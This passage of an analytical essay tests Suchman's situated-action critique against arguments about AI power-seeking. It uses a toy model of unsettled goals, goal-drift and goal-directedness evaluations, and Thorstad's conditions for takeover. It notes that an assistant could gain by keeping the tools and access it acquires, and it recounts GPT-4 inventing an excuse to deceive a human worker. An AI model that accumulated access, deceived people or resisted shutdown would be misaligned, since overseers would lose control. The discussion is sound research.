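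Language model agents come closer to what Suchman described, since they can revise a goal during a task. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* argues that both people and language model agents make decisions about their goals and can be mistaken about their real goals. It gives the example of hunger strikers, who decide against one of their most basic drives, though the author believes that nearly all of them still drink. A model's reasoning could likewise lead it to drop a goal it had been acting on, or to adopt one that nobody gave it.

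Researchers can measure how often this happens. Arike and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over long runs. All the agents drifted to some extent. The best, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in the hardest setting. These models are now old, and their goals came from written instructions that stayed in the context, so the experiment is weak evidence about goals a model acquires in training.

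*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes further and proposes using a model's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it keeps to its goals. Regulators could then set limits for particular uses. If such measurements prove reliable, engineers could partly control how stable an agent's goals are, as they already can with how closely it follows a plan.

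### Goals that form at the junction

An agent with unsettled goals may also have its own reason to want power. Suppose the earlier agent, which can go to outcome A or to a junction leading to B, C and D, doesn't yet know how much it will like any of these outcomes. Each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent goes to A, it gets 0.5 on average.

If it goes to the junction, it finds out on arrival how much it likes B, C and D, and picks the best. All three values are below *x* with probability *x*³, so the density of the highest value is 3*x*², and its average is

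∫ *x* × 3*x*² d*x* (from 0 to 1) = 3/4

The junction is therefore worth 0.75 and A only 0.5. An agent whose goals are already settled has only a 75% chance of preferring the junction, because A might be its favourite. An agent that has yet to discover its goals has no favourite, so it should always go to the junction. In this case, unsettled goals make instrumental convergence stronger.

Economists know this pattern well. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps studied people who choose between menus before they know what they will want from them, and so have reason to prefer a longer menu. The woman looking for a flat is in this position if she expects to learn what she likes by viewing flats, and she would then be sensible to arrange several viewings before signing anything.

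But the result depends on her caring now about what she will want later. An agent might care only about its present goal and expect to have a new, unrelated one by the time it reaches the junction. It would then expect its later self to choose among B, C and D more or less at random. For its present goal, the junction is worth the average of the three values, which is as likely to be below the value of A as above it.

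| What the agent cares about | Chance that it goes to the junction |
|---|---|
| Its present goal, which it expects to keep | 75% |
| Whatever goal it has when it reaches the junction | 100% |
| Its present goal, which it expects to lose by then | 50% |

An agent in the last row has no bias towards keeping its options open, although it would have a reason to stop its goal from changing if it could.

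On the most literal reading of Suchman's claim about goals, the agent discovers how much it likes an outcome only after reaching it. It then has nothing to guide its choice at the junction, so the junction is worth 0.5, the same as A, and keeping options open has no value. The reassuring result therefore requires either goals that appear too late to guide a choice or an agent that does not care about its future goals.

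People usually do care about the goals they will have later. A thirty-year-old saves for retirement with little idea of what she will want at seventy. The definition of a policy doesn't give an AI the same concern, but training might. An assistant that receives a new request every hour, and earns reward whenever it satisfies one, is in much the same position as the agent in the middle row, since its next goal depends on what the next person asks. It would do better on average by keeping the tools and access it has acquired. If each request starts from scratch, as it often does in training, the assistant has little opportunity to learn to keep them.

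### Long-range steering

Suchman's arguments are also a reason to doubt how much an agent can influence distant outcomes. If every step depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate, an agent will meet more surprises on the way to a more distant outcome, so one might expect it to have less influence over the result.

Current AI agents give little support to that expectation, at least in software, where they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model completes it in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour.

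Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person 24 hours. If one uncorrected mistake ruined everything, and each hour of the work carried the same risk, the agent would need to get through each hour successfully with probability

0.5^(1/24) ≈ 0.972

Agents can make mistakes and still finish a long task, because they can run the program, read the error message and try something else. Much of what lets them finish is the kind of improvisation Suchman described, and agents that improvise well can steer towards outcomes many steps away.

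The measurements have limits. A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and the agent might need far less time. Files and test programs mostly stay as the agent left them, whereas people will respond if they notice someone trying to gain power over them. The agent receives its goal from someone else. Soares argued that ability at long tasks goes together with wanting things in his sense, because an agent that stopped at every obstacle would never finish. That fits what agents do on the tasks they are given, but we can't infer from it what they would steer towards if nobody gave them a task.

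An agent may also be able to do more than it does. Everitt and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They used small subtasks to estimate each model's abilities, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan. They then gave it a larger task that required several of these abilities, and compared its performance with what they would expect if it used them fully. A model that can measure blocks accurately but measures only some of them would do worse on the larger task than its abilities allow.

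Most of the models were not fully goal-directed by this standard. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts affected it only moderately. Newer models may do better, but the distinction is still useful because a time horizon shows that a model can complete a task of a certain length, not that it will apply the same effort to every goal.

### Whether power is useful, and whether an agent would take it

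Suchman's arguments do little to weaken the premise that power is useful, and one of them supports it. People who cannot foresee what they will need benefit from carrying things that are useful in many situations, such as money or a spare paddle. An agent that had planned every step in advance would know which tools it needed and could leave the rest behind.

Incomplete instructions also leave room for instrumental steps. If Suchman's point about plans holds for instructions to machines, people who use an AI agent cannot specify every step in advance, and the agent has to devise some means of its own, which may include steps they did not think of. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes both great promise and great risk in giving AI systems capacities to act that passive systems lack.

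But a means is useful only to an agent that can use it in its circumstances. A key is no help without a locked door, and money is not much help to an agent that nobody will trade with. Chapman writes in his book that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and he attributes the later difference to technologies that accumulated through culture, not to greater intelligence. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence brings power by itself. It is less reassuring about AI systems, which already have access to much of what human culture has accumulated.

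The critique bears more on whether an agent would actually pursue power. An agent that chooses each action afresh can take opportunities that no plan mentioned, as Pengi does when another bee becomes an easier target, but it can drop them just as quickly. This suggests that a strongly situated agent might gain some power when the chance arises without sustaining a long effort to get more. Agents have already taken instrumental steps that nobody planned for them, and Stratechery, a technology newsletter, locates the risk in agents that pursue goals in ways people "didn't expect or intend".

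Thorstad sets much more demanding conditions for a catastrophe. The agent must either care far too little about people losing control, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that harm. He calls the second condition "rapid swamping". An agent whose wants vary with its circumstances seems less likely to keep one overwhelming goal long enough to carry out a takeover. But it might still care too little about people in every situation, in which case no single goal would need to last.

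### Arrangements of people and machines

So far we have treated the agent as a single system whose behaviour we could predict if we knew enough about its goals and abilities. Suchman questions this starting point in the 2007 edition of her book. She asks how people and technologies together produce "the effect of machines-as-agents", rather than argue about whether machines have agency, and recommends studying the extended networks behind a machine as well as the machine itself.

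A 2016 paper on autonomous weapons by Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber rejects the idea that autonomy is "an intrinsic capacity of an entity". In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw partly on this argument and apply the same view to current AI. They argue that agency is something people attribute to each other and to things, so it makes no sense to call one model more agentic than the last. They also suspect that attributing agency to AI is convenient for companies, which can then blame the "agent" for what their product did.

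This directly contradicts the proposal to measure a model's agency and set legal limits on it. Part of the dispute is about the word "agency". A robot that can get past closed doors will do so whether or not anyone considers it an agent, and a test of how persistently a model keeps to its goals could be accurate even if people never agreed on what agency is. Timaite and Castelle are more convincing about responsibility, since a high score on such a test would not settle who should answer for any harm the model causes.

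Their view also affects how we interpret particular incidents. In one popular story, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, deceived a person into helping it get past a test designed to keep out machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) calls a well-known version of this story wildly misleading. The researchers had told the model to hire a human to get past the test and had given it a false name and a credit card. By OpenAI's account, the model did make up its own excuse when the worker asked whether it was a robot. But a prediction based on the model alone would have left out most of what made the deception possible.

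Suchman's approach changes what one is trying to predict. The usual question is what an agent with almost any goal would do. One could also ask what a company, its model, the program that runs the model and the people who use it would tend to do together. Instrumental convergence may apply rather well to this combination, since a company with almost any aim needs money, computers and permission to operate. Suchman might not welcome this reconstruction, because it treats the company as one large agent.

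The narrower view is still needed alongside the wider one. If a model can get past its owners' controls, its behaviour will explain much of what happens next. But a system could also be hard to switch off without ever resisting. Suppose a hospital uses a model to arrange its staff rota and has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it by hand. The model might accept a shutdown command immediately, but the managers might never give one. To predict whether they would, a researcher would need to know about the hospital's contracts and staffing, whether it kept a backup, and how the model behaves in tests.
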